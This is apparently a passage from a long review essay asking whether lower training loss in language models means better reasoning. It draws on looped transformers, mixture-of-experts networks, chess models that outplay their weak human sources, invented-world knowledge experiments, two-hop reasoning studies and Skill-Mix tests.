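They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and tested them on four kinds of task. Recall questions are factual questions with no source to consult. Reading questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The maths problems are school-level word problems, and the variable puzzles are exercises such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?". The table gives perplexity, where lower is better, and average scores out of 100.

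| Network | Perplexity | Recall | Reading | Maths | Variables |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 layers, run once | 8.75 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 33.0 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 8 layers, run three times | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| 24 layers, run once | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

The first two networks differ in loss by less than 0.01 bits per token, and so do the next two. Within each pair, recall is about the same, but the looped network is better at reading and maths and far better at the variable puzzles. Saunshi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared networks at equal loss during training.

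The last row is even harder to reconcile with treating loss as a measure of reasoning. Its network takes 24 steps, the same as the looped networks in the second and fourth rows, but has more separate parameters. Going from 4 layers run six times to 24 separate layers lowers the loss by about 0.25 bits per token and raises recall from 6.7 to 11.2, but the score on variable puzzles falls from 56.9 to 47.5. Maths improves over the same range, though not steadily.

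But extra steps also lower the loss. Four layers run once had a perplexity of 10.12, so running them six times lowered the loss by about 0.2 bits per token without adding parameters. That is a large reduction, and it counts in favour of depth. Some of it may not come from reasoning, since extra steps can also help with things like grammar or working out whom "she" refers to. They even raised recall from 1.8 to 6.7.

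Saunshi and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of looping without reducing the number of parameters. They trained a full 24-layer network with a penalty that pushed successive blocks of layers to have similar weights. In the best version, perplexity barely changed (7.38 instead of 7.40), but the maths score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and the variable puzzle score from 47.5 to 57.2. A weaker penalty lowered the variable puzzle score to 42.5, so either the effect depends on the strength of the penalty or these scores are rather noisy. They say it is an open question why looping should favour reasoning.

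### Adding storage instead of steps

Conversely, one can add parameters without adding computation per token. In a *mixture of experts*, each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters ("experts"), and the network sends each token to only a few of them. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared networks that use two experts per token with ordinary networks.

One test was to memorise a phone book of made-up names and numbers. The largest phone book a network could learn depended on its total number of parameters, including those in experts that were idle for any given token. Another test was to find the shortest route between two points in a graph of 50 points. Wider layers helped on this test, but extra experts hardly did.

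The same difference appeared after training on real text. At equal perplexity, mixtures of experts answered questions about the world better than ordinary networks did, and performed about as well on common-sense and mathematical reasoning. This is nearly the reverse of the looping result, since the advantage at equal loss is now in recall.

Jelassi and colleagues kept the number of layers fixed, and reasoning improved when they made the layers wider. Widening the layers increases the work done at each step but not the number of steps, so the two results don't support a simple rule that parameters give knowledge and steps give reasoning.

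In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked how best to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger network and more training text. The best split favoured a larger network for factual questions and more text for programming. The proportions of factual and programming material in the training text could have caused this difference, so they varied them at their smallest budget, and the difference remained. They guess that facts are harder to compress than code and so take up more parameters.

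They used programming as a stand-in for reasoning, which is debatable because much of programming is remembering function names. As they changed the mix of training text, the loss on two collections of web pages rose and fell with the loss on factual questions, while the loss on a collection of code followed the loss on programming tasks. None of the three reflected both skills. Whether a falling loss means more knowledge or more skill at programming therefore depends partly on the text used to measure it, and this also applies when OpenAI reports loss on its own codebase.

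### Later checks

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, repeated the comparison more systematically, with 116 training runs. Every network ran 20 layers per token, but some looped the middle layers two, four or eight times. They found that running a block $r$ times reduces loss about as much as $r^{0.46}$ separate blocks, so running it four times is equivalent to about 1.9 blocks. Changing how information passed between loops raised the exponent to 0.65, so the exponent isn't a fixed property of looping.

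The results supported the claim about knowledge. With the same amount of computation, looped networks had a higher loss than ordinary ones and did worse on factual questions, and adding loops generally made both worse. The evidence on reasoning is less clear. On maths problems and variable puzzles, looped and ordinary networks differed no more than repeated runs of the same network did, and Schwethelm and colleagues call the question unresolved. Most of their networks were smaller than those in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* and trained on much less text, so a real difference could have been too small to detect. In their largest comparison, a single pair of runs, the looped network had around 40% of the parameters of the ordinary one. Its loss on general text was clearly higher, but it did about as well on the variable puzzles. That fits the idea that a lack of parameters harms reasoning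 less than recall, but it isn't evidence that looping makes a network reason better.

*Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that running four layers three times did slightly better than 12 separate layers on a grammar test, but that sharing parameters had more effect on a test of keeping track of things mentioned in a text. This complicates the picture, since one might have expected looping to suit the tracking test, which sounds more like a test of reasoning than the grammar test does.

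In *What Survives a Loop?* (2026), letting a looped text predictor look back at its earlier passes lowered its loss on new text from 3.289 to 3.259, but raised its accuracy at choosing answers by only about one percentage point. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports a larger mismatch in networks trained on limited text. Going from 12 layers to 48 cut the loss on the training text from 1.88 to 1.26, while accuracy on a grammar test fell from 75% to 71%. The deeper networks may just have memorised more of the training text.

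### Why this doesn't make reasoning optional

Two networks can reach the same loss with different balances of knowledge and reasoning. If the variable puzzles are a fair test of one kind of reasoning, that reasoning can even get worse over some range while the loss falls.

Loss is a poor guide to reasoning when the design of the network changes, but a better one when the same design gets larger. Among the ordinary networks that Saunshi and colleagues trained, going from 8 layers to 12 and then 24 lowered the loss and improved the scores on all four kinds of task.

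These experiments also don't show that loss can keep falling without better reasoning. The best of the ordinary networks in the table scored 11 out of 100 on recall, so it could have lowered its loss much further just by learning more facts. None of the experiments came close to the point where a network has no more facts to learn.

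## Chess models trained only on weak players

The looping experiments compared networks with each other. Chess ratings help compare a network with the people who wrote its training text, because they can score both. A player's rating comes from results against other rated players, and a 200-point lead means winning roughly 75% of the time (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024, *Maia-2*). Researchers can therefore train a model only on games between weak players and check whether it plays better than all of them.

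In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character of game records, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", from the free chess website Lichess. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The models were given the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings, the rules of chess or a view of the board. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

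Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, whose Lichess ratings the researchers had measured at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. The researchers repeated this at several *temperatures*. At temperature 1, a model samples moves according to its predicted probabilities, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The first had learned only to predict its players' moves, yet it was rated nearly 500 points above the best of them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. The gains appeared only at low temperatures.

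### Exact imitation plays like the average

Zhang and colleagues use the word *transcendence* for a model that imitates a group and scores higher than every member of it. Suppose there are $k$ players, and $f_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$. Each move has a reward $r(x,y)$, such as the chance of winning after it. Let $R(f)$ be the average reward, over a set of test positions, of choosing moves with probabilities $f$. If $\hat f$ is the model, transcendence means that

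$$R(\hat f)>\max_i R(f_i)$$

Their Proposition 1 gives conditions under which this can't happen. Suppose all the players face the same positions, and each is equally likely to have supplied any given move. The predictor with the lowest possible loss is then the plain average of the players' probabilities. Rewards average in the same way, so

$$R(\hat f)=\frac1k\sum_i R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

A perfect imitation of a crowd, sampled at temperature 1, does as well as a randomly chosen member of the crowd, however much reasoning the prediction took. A network might need to analyze a position deeply to predict which blunder a weak player will make there, but it would still make that blunder as often as the players do.

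Under the equal-sampling condition, any score above the best player's has to come from changing the predicted probabilities. Without that condition, a group whose members mostly write about what they know best can produce a better average (see the next section).

### Low temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature to $\tau$ raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

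$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_z p(z)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six errors 10% of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly and samples at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it does so $0.4^2/(0.4^2+6\times0.1^2)$, or about 73%, of the time. At 0.25 the figure is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

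Low-temperature sampling works as a vote because the model gives each move a probability equal to its share of the group's choices. The vote is by plurality, so 40% can be enough to win. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best player at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always playing its most probable move. The group can be a single person. Someone who knows the right move but often slips at random will lose to a low-temperature copy of themselves.

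If the best move and one of the errors swap shares, so that 40% of choices go to the same tempting mistake and only 10% to the best move, sampling picks the best move 10% of the time and the vote never picks it.

In real chess, weak players' mistakes can average out, but some mistakes are shared. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* describes nine networks called Maia, each trained to predict the moves of Lichess players in one rating band. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. But they also show a position in which the models predict a tempting wrong pawn move for players below about 1500, so a committee of 1100-rated players would play it. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up to the ChessFormer work, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the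 averaging effect *skill denoising*. They say that it requires uncorrelated errors, and that non-experts' errors are rarely uncorrelated because people share misconceptions.

### Where the gain arises

To find out which moves improved, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at near-zero temperature against Stockfish level 1. For each of the model's turns, about 38 per game, they sampled 100 moves from the model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate its chance of winning after each one.

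| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Changing the temperature gained about two percentage points per move on average, but it made little difference in many positions and gained more than five points in some. This fits the familiar pattern of weak players, who play sensibly for a while and then give away a piece. If different players would lose the piece through different moves, a vote among them selects a move that keeps it.

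The vote removed every error in the worked example, but here agreement with Stockfish's first choice rose only from about 23% to 30%. Some of the remaining disagreement is harmless, since many positions have several good moves. But a third of the moves at near-zero temperature were outside Stockfish's top five. Either the players share many of their errors or the network is fairly bad at predicting the vote.

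Low temperatures also helped ordinary language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answer reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, so the benefit isn't limited to chess. But this isn't evidence of transcendence, because the experiment had no scores for the people who wrote those models' training text.

### Better than every player, but in what way?

Suppose winning a game depends on finding the best move in ten positions like the one in the worked example. A player who finds the best move 40% of the time gets all ten right about once in 10,000 games, whereas the vote gets them right every time. Each player finds each of these moves fairly often, so the model is more consistent than the players but has not found any move that was beyond them.

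The vote can also discard the deeper reasoning of a few players. If one player in fifty always sees a long winning combination and nobody else does, its first move gets 2% of the vote. The model plays that move 2% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperatures near zero. In that position, it plays worse than the player who sees the combination.

Zhang and colleagues accept this limit. They describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it is no evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert couldn't. This is what one would expect from chess on the breadth view.

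A player can gain hundreds of rating points either by blundering less or by seeing further ahead, so a rating alone can't show which happened. Puzzles that need several correct moves in a row are a better test of seeing ahead. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a blog post on Lichess, reports results for three Maia models on 20,552 puzzles, with no search allowed. Counting only complete solutions, the models trained on players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900 performed at 1336, 1362 and 1363. Puzzles have their own rating scale, so the 1336 doesn't show that Maia 1100 solves more than the players it learned from. But training on players rated 800 points higher added only 27 points, so the model gained very little of whatever advantage the stronger players had at puzzles.

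### Why the model capped at 1500 stopped there

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its training data. They sampled a million games from each training set, took the positions that had occurred more than 100 times (about 3,000 per set), and measured the entropy of the players' moves, which is higher when players spread their choices over more moves. They divided the entropy by its highest possible value to compare positions with different numbers of legal moves. The average was highest for the set capped at 1000 and lowest for the set capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way.

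That may be right, but the test gives it little support. It compares only three training sets, and positions that occur that often come mostly from openings and endgames. Entropy also doesn't distinguish scattered errors from shared ones. In the worked example, swapping the probabilities of the best move and an error leaves the entropy at 2.5 bits but changes the vote from always right to always wrong.

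Another explanation is that stronger players look further ahead, and a network without search can't match them. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had noticed the same pattern in Maia. The weakest models appeared to outplay the people they imitated, but Maia 1900 was rated hundreds of points below the players it imitated, except in bullet chess, where players have almost no time to plan.

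They then added a search that tried 50 lines of play before each prediction, using the models' own estimates of who was winning. At its best setting, search raised the share of human moves predicted correctly from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated 1100, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900. After some adjustment, it also lowered the loss. The improvement is rather small, even for the stronger players, but it is direct evidence that reasoning ahead helps predict people, and that it helps more when those people reason ahead themselves.

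The effect on playing strength is much larger. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a 355-million-parameter transformer trained on 91 million human games with the players' ratings attached. With its rating set to 2500 and playing its most probable move, Allie lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400. When it searched an average of 50 steps per move, with more steps where a human would think for longer, it performed at about 2530 against players rated around 2500. It had still learned only from human games. The network already contained much of what Allie needed to play at that level, but it had to search during play to use it.

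The 1500 ceiling can't simply be the limit of what a single forward pass can do. BT4, the transformer in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), has only 15 layers and plays at grandmaster level without search. It learned from games it had played against itself with search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a group of networks that imitate a stronger, slower teacher and reach up to human master strength with almost no search. In these cases the teacher looks ahead, and training stores some of the results in the network's weights.

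The ChessFormer capped at 1500 had enough parameters, at 50 million, to play better than it did. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) reports matches between a new 210-million-parameter network and older models, with every model playing its most probable legal move. The new network was 363 points stronger than the capped ChessFormer, but only 166 points stronger than a model of the ChessFormer's size that had learned from a wider range of players. Indirectly, this puts the model trained on the wider range about 200 points above the capped ChessFormer, so training on better games makes a better imitator, at least in this range.

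Training on games by top players again appears to add little strength. Badanin trained the network further on games by players rated 2200 and above, which raised its rating from 1837 to 1890 on a scale set by Stockfish (not comparable with Lichess ratings). He then made 14 versions that each imitate one top player, and all were within 40 points of 1890. The version based on Hikaru Nakamura moved closest to its player's style and lost the most strength.

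Diversity among players and looking ahead probably both matter. Weak players' errors are often careless, and a vote among many players removes those errors. Good players' strength depends more on calculation, which their moves don't show.

### Positions on which nobody voted

A good objection to describing all this as a vote is that later in a game, there is usually no record of what anyone did in the position. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, checked 100 games by a similar model and found that by the tenth turn none of them matched a game in the training set. From then on the model usually has to estimate what the players would do, and it's hard to see how it could do that without working out where the pieces are.

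The players didn't have to work out where the pieces were, because Lichess shows them the board. The model gets only the list of moves, so it plays blindfold, which few people rated 1000 could do for a whole game. This is a modest example of Yudkowsky's asymmetry between writing text and predicting it.

Fairly good evidence indicates that the networks learn to track the board. Karvonen trained a 50-million-parameter model on 16 million Lichess games and used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the board position from the network's internal activity. The probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for a network with random weights. Empty squares and pieces that haven't moved are easy to guess, but *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that leaving these out lowered a similar probe's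 score only from 0.99 to 0.98 (out of 1).

A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. To test for this, Karvonen erased a piece from the network's internal board without changing the text, then checked whether its next moves were legal on a board without that piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 41% to 92%.

He also found that the model estimates how good the players are. After 20 random opening moves, it won only 16.7% of its games against a weak level of Stockfish, but raising its internal estimate of the players' skill increased this to 43.2%. In normal games, the same change added less than three percentage points. Perhaps random openings look like beginners' play, so the model predicts a beginner's moves although it can do better, in which case imitation can hide ability as well as blunders. But the training data included games by players rated above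 2050, so these results don't show that the model plays better than the players it learned from.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) are more sceptical in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess models and had an opponent choose legal moves meant to lead each model into an illegal reply. The models with the most training data made legal moves over 99.7% of the time in ordinary games, yet the opponent could force errors from every model. Against one trained on 16 million Lichess games, it succeeded in under 40% of games that began normally and in 86% of those that began with 60 random moves. In another attack on this model, most of the illegal replies were also illegal on the board that a probe read from the network, which suggests that the network represented the board correctly but didn't use that representation to choose its move.

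Their probes read only the last layer, whereas Karvonen's worked best about three-quarters of the way through the network, so the two findings may be compatible. The network probably does use an internal representation of the board, but it is unreliable and gets worse in strange positions. Keeping track of the board may also take fewer dependent steps than it seems. "Nf3" names both a piece and the square it lands on, so the latest move to a square often shows which piece is there.

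A model of the board explains how the vote can extend to new positions, but not how a network could play better than the vote. A network can know the rules and still judge positions poorly. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network on Stockfish's choices, leaving out every position with certain extra pieces, such as three white queens. On boards with such extra pieces, 97% of the network's moves were still legal, but only 30% matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56% on ordinary boards. On artificial boards crowded with up to 15 knights, 90% of its moves were legal and 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. The network received the board as input, so losing track of the pieces can't explain the drop.

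## Simulated specialists who each know part of an invented world

The chess players all faced much the same positions, so a model could beat them only by averaging out their errors. Most text comes from people writing about different subjects, such as tax lawyers on tax and potters on glazes. A model trained on both might know more than either group without averaging out anyone's errors. To study this, Abreu and colleagues built an artificial world in which they controlled what every author knew.

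The invented world has the structure of a graph of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, but a language model replaced the names with invented ones. It has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts of 39 kinds. One fact is that the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis is Ithryndor Glaciaris. Because the names are invented, no model's earlier training data can contain these facts.

Each simulated expert has its own copy of the graph, usually with errors. An error swaps one entity for another of the same type, so a film might get the wrong screenwriter but never a country in that role. Each expert's paragraphs describe entities, with one stock sentence per fact. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on all the experts' paragraphs, still by next-token prediction, and then had it complete each true fact.

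### Averaging out errors

In the *denoising* experiment, each expert knows a random share of the facts and makes independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it stayed close to 20%, as the voting argument from chess predicts.

On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts give the true answer. The researchers made the errors independent, so the other 80 are wrong in many different ways and the true answer usually gets the most votes.

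### Trusting the right specialist

In *selection*, experts write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters of related facts and gave each expert more knowledge of some clusters than of others. If an expert is right about a fraction $s$ of a cluster, the expert includes a fact from it with probability $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=1$, experts never write about clusters they know nothing about. At $\alpha=0.8$, they include a fifth of the facts from those clusters and get them all wrong.

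With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts (about 545). Accuracy rose as $\alpha$ increased from 0.8 to 1.

The test questions don't name an author, so the model gives the answer that most often followed similar wording in training. Specialists wrote most of the text with that wording, so the model doesn't need to assess who is trustworthy.

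The theorem behind this concerns two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $g(a\mid x)$ be the share of the text on question $x$ that $a$ wrote, and $r_x(f_a)$ the average score of $a$'s answers to it. An exact imitation of the text scores the average of the two experts, weighted by how much each wrote. If it beats both of them over a set of test questions, then

$$\mathbb E_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

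So whoever writes more on a question must, on the whole, also be better at it. This follows from adding the condition for beating $a$ to the condition for beating $b$.

Suppose half the questions are about tax and half about glazes. A tax lawyer and a potter are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's, so both score 50% overall. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the text is right $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of the time. The expression in the theorem is $0.8\times0.6=0.48$ for tax and $(-0.8)\times(-0.6)=0.48$ for glazes. If both had written equally about everything, the expression would be zero and the model would score 50%, the same as the lawyer and the potter.

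The 74% is at temperature 1. Selection can therefore lift even a plain average above every author, which voting can't do.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the lawyer is also right 60% of the time about glazes, and the potter only 70%. The expression is still positive, at 0.27, but the model scores 71%, below the lawyer's 75%.

The experiment is a less pure test of selection than it sounds. If 100 experts each know a different 1% of the facts and nothing else, then at $\alpha=0.8$ there are about 20 false statements of each fact for every true one. The simulation seems to scatter those errors at random, as in the denoising experiment, so voting probably explains part of the result. If all 20 false statements repeated the same misconception, the specialist would lose the vote.

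### Joining facts that no specialist holds together

Suppose the film expert knows that Ithryndor Glaciaris wrote Glyndor Aetheralis, and the prize expert knows that Ithryndor Glaciaris received the Xyphorian Starblossom. Neither can say which award the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis received, because the film expert doesn't know about the award and the prize expert doesn't know who wrote the film. Anyone who has read both experts can look up the screenwriter and then that person's award.

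Abreu and colleagues call this *generalisation*. They gave each expert a single cluster, about 11 facts on average, and no false beliefs. Because the task is harder, they used a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. Besides the usual paragraphs, they trained it on up to 80,000 two-step sentences in which one expert knew both facts. They then tested it on about 65,000 two-step questions that crossed from one expert's cluster to another's.

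The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. Rewording the paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write the linking name before its answer raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the name first turns generalisation back into selection, because each half of the question is then one that some expert has answered.

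Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. In the proposed theoretical explanation, a network can either memorise every two-step answer separately or store each single fact once and learn to look up two in a row. The second solution is simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, which depends on how complex it is to learn to join facts. A learner that always chose the simplest solution would then answer every crossing question correctly.

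The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, and the network had to store the individual facts anyway to predict the paragraphs. Unless the fixed overhead is very large, the theory predicts a much higher score than 34%. Evidently, either real training doesn't find the simplest solution, or joining facts takes more overhead in a transformer than the theory assumes.

Generalisation is the borderline case between breadth and depth. None of the authors knows the conclusion, but reaching it only requires combining two facts, and the prize expert could have done that after reading a single sentence by the film expert. A right answer is therefore mostly evidence of wide reading. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover *skill discovery*, by which they presumably mean acquiring an ability that none of the sources has.

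The wrong answers may be more informative. Although the model had learned what every expert knew, it usually failed to draw even the easy conclusions. However, its training text contained no two-step sentences that combined different experts' knowledge, so training never directly rewarded it for getting them right. In real text, somebody has usually written about both the film and the prize.

### Why one joining step is hard

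The same difficulty occurs outside this invented world. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts about fictional people, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could repeat each fact and answered well when they wrote out the steps, but when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance.

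The models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document. Llama 3 8B also got about 20% right when the second fact was a real one from its original training, such as who created the programming language Scala.

The order of the layers is part of the explanation. To join two facts in one forward pass, an ordinary transformer has to find the linking name early enough to leave layers for the second lookup. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network from scratch on invented facts. It joined two facts reliably only if the second had already served as the second step of another question. Accuracy stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only on its own, because the lower layers had always found the answer and the upper layers had learned only to pass it on.

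That may be why more two-step examples helped in Abreu and colleagues' experiment, since more of the facts would have served as a second step.

A looped network ought to help, because its second pass can use whatever the first pass stores, and it did help in this eight-layer experiment. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, note that controlled studies of this problem usually train the network to predict only the answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. They tested questions whose linking entity had never linked two facts in training. An ordinary transformer and two looped ones got at most 1.2% right under either kind of training. (They suggest that looping works when there are many more two-step examples per fact.)

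They then designed a looped network that feeds the linking name into the second pass in the same form as an input word. Their best version reached at least 98% accuracy and stayed there when trained only on answers. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell, ending anywhere from 14% to 86% in different runs, although it could still recall both facts. The training text had no two-step sentences about the entities in these questions, so forgetting how to join their facts didn't directly raise the loss.

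These were tiny networks in a world of 1,000 entities. Larger models do better, but performance improves slowly with size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models trained in the ordinary way on public text need one extra step to find a person's year of birth. Most models scored close to chance. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. In *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), three large open models combined two real facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time without writing out their reasoning.

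### Combining skills in ordinary text

An older theory is much more optimistic. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argues that the ability to combine skills comes almost automatically as the loss falls. It treats text as short pieces, and understanding each piece takes several skills drawn at random from a long list. One skill might be working out whom "they" refers to, and another might be knowing that demonstrations can turn violent.

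If a model misunderstands 10% of the pieces, a larger model with half the *excess loss* (the part above the lowest achievable loss) misunderstands about 5%. When the pieces are joined in twos, about 10% of the joined pieces contain something the larger model misunderstands, so it does as well on joined pieces as the smaller model did on single ones. Because the skills are random, each joined piece can be treated as a random collection of pairs of skills. The calculation that guaranteed the smaller model some competence at single skills therefore guarantees the larger model the same competence at pairs.

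By the scaling laws of the time, halving the excess loss took roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Each such increase doubles the number of skills a model can combine, so three increases take it from single skills to groups of eight. Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after 10 billion tokens. After 10 trillion tokens, it would handle most groups of eight well. There are about $10^{32}$ such groups, so it can have seen only a tiny fraction of them.

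The theory depends mainly on the assumption that text mixes skills at random. If tax law and glaze chemistry never occur in the same piece of text, the theory guarantees nothing about a question that needs both. It also counts the skills a passage uses, not the steps that depend on one another. A sentence can contain a metaphor and a joke without either depending on the other.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the idea into a test. They listed 101 skills and 100 fairly rare topics, and asked chatbots for a few sentences on a random topic that used $k$ random skills. One task was to write about dueling, using self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote a boast by a duelist who claims to be nimble, "like most others of my reputation", and says that only uneven ground could bring defeat. The researchers themselves took over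 seven minutes on average to complete tasks with four skills.

When the best of three attempts counted, GPT-4 got full marks on 94% of tasks with two skills, 52% with four and 36% with five. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters got 28% with two skills and 2% with three. In the strictest version, which dropped the most common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill outright, GPT-4's score with five skills fell to 12%.

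Yu and colleagues then estimated how much of this GPT-4 could have copied. They used the frequency of the skills and topics in a large public collection of web text to calculate that the collection would contain at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so more than a third of its successes must have been new combinations. With six skills, the figures were 0.1% and 8%, so nearly all of its successes were new.

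The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, though related skills surely occur together more often than that. It also uses the public collection as a stand-in for GPT-4's own training text. The six-skill result can tolerate large errors in both assumptions. But GPT-4 was trained further after text prediction, so the test doesn't show at which stage it learned to combine skills.

In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues further trained two small chatbots on about 14,000 short texts written by GPT-4. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the chatbots on combining skills from other categories, such as logic and physical knowledge. On combinations of three skills, Llama 2 13B's score rose from 4% to 37% and Mistral 7B's from 8% to 49%. Training Llama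 only on texts with a single skill raised its score on single skills from 46% to 87%, but its score on combinations of three only from 4% to 5%.

Combining seems to be partly a separate skill, which a model can learn from examples and apply to new material. Zhao and colleagues say this goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only skills in the training text. This finding also agrees with the invented-world results, where examples of joined facts helped.

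Later work with reinforcement learning found that models handle some kinds of combination better than others. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately mostly failed at problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports 60% to 70% success on new combinations in programs that simulate bouncing objects, such as a rotating box that also moves. Its explanation is that one can often combine programs by merging their parts, whereas combining mathematical skills may take a new line of reasoning.

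Both also included problems that needed an idea absent from training. The bouncing-object tests, for example, had perfectly periodic paths, and solving these requires finding a quantity that stays constant. Success on these stayed near zero, even though the model had become good at new combinations. It had only 4 billion parameters, so its failure is weak evidence about what the largest models of 2026 can discover.

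## Letting a model reason before it predicts ordinary text

In the invented world, the model combined two facts much more often when it could write the linking name before its answer. A forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps, and the same limit applies when a model predicts ordinary text. A chemist may spend an afternoon working out the last line of a paragraph, but the network has to predict each token of that line in one pass.

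Roughly speaking, a transformer with 60 layers takes 60 steps in a row for every token, whether the token is "the" or the result of a chemist's afternoon of work. A longer preceding passage gives the network more information but doesn't allow more steps in a row, because a layer can read what lower layers computed for earlier tokens but not what higher layers computed. Written reasoning gets around this limit because each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer. A model that writes 1,000 tokens before predicting can take about 60,000 steps in a row.

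When a model trains on human text, any intermediate steps the author wrote down serve the same purpose as the model's own reasoning, so it matters how often authors include them.

### Finished work and the steps behind it

In 2023, Steve Newman argued in *Process vs. Product* that language models were broad but shallow because they learn from finished work. Their training data includes the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots, and working programs but not the debugging behind them. Schools teach children a procedure for long multiplication rather than just showing them many correct products. GPT-4, which was trained mostly on the products, failed to multiply 3523 by 5573 in all ten of Newman's attempts.

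People don't write in reading order. A textbook author may stop mid-paragraph, notice that it depends on an idea from a later chapter, and go back to change the outline. The next word in the printed book doesn't show that this happened.

Newman also mentions a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every twenty or thirty words, and takes this to mean that most of training goes toward learning tone and word choice. The figure is rough, but if it is close to right, reasoning is quite common in text, and most of it is presumably short enough to be done in one forward pass.

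Plenty of text does record reasoning steps. Proofs and worked solutions list them, and programmers on forums post their failed attempts and error messages before anyone finds the fix. Models learn from this text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) notes that ordinary pretraining gives models some ability to reason in writing before any reinforcement learning.

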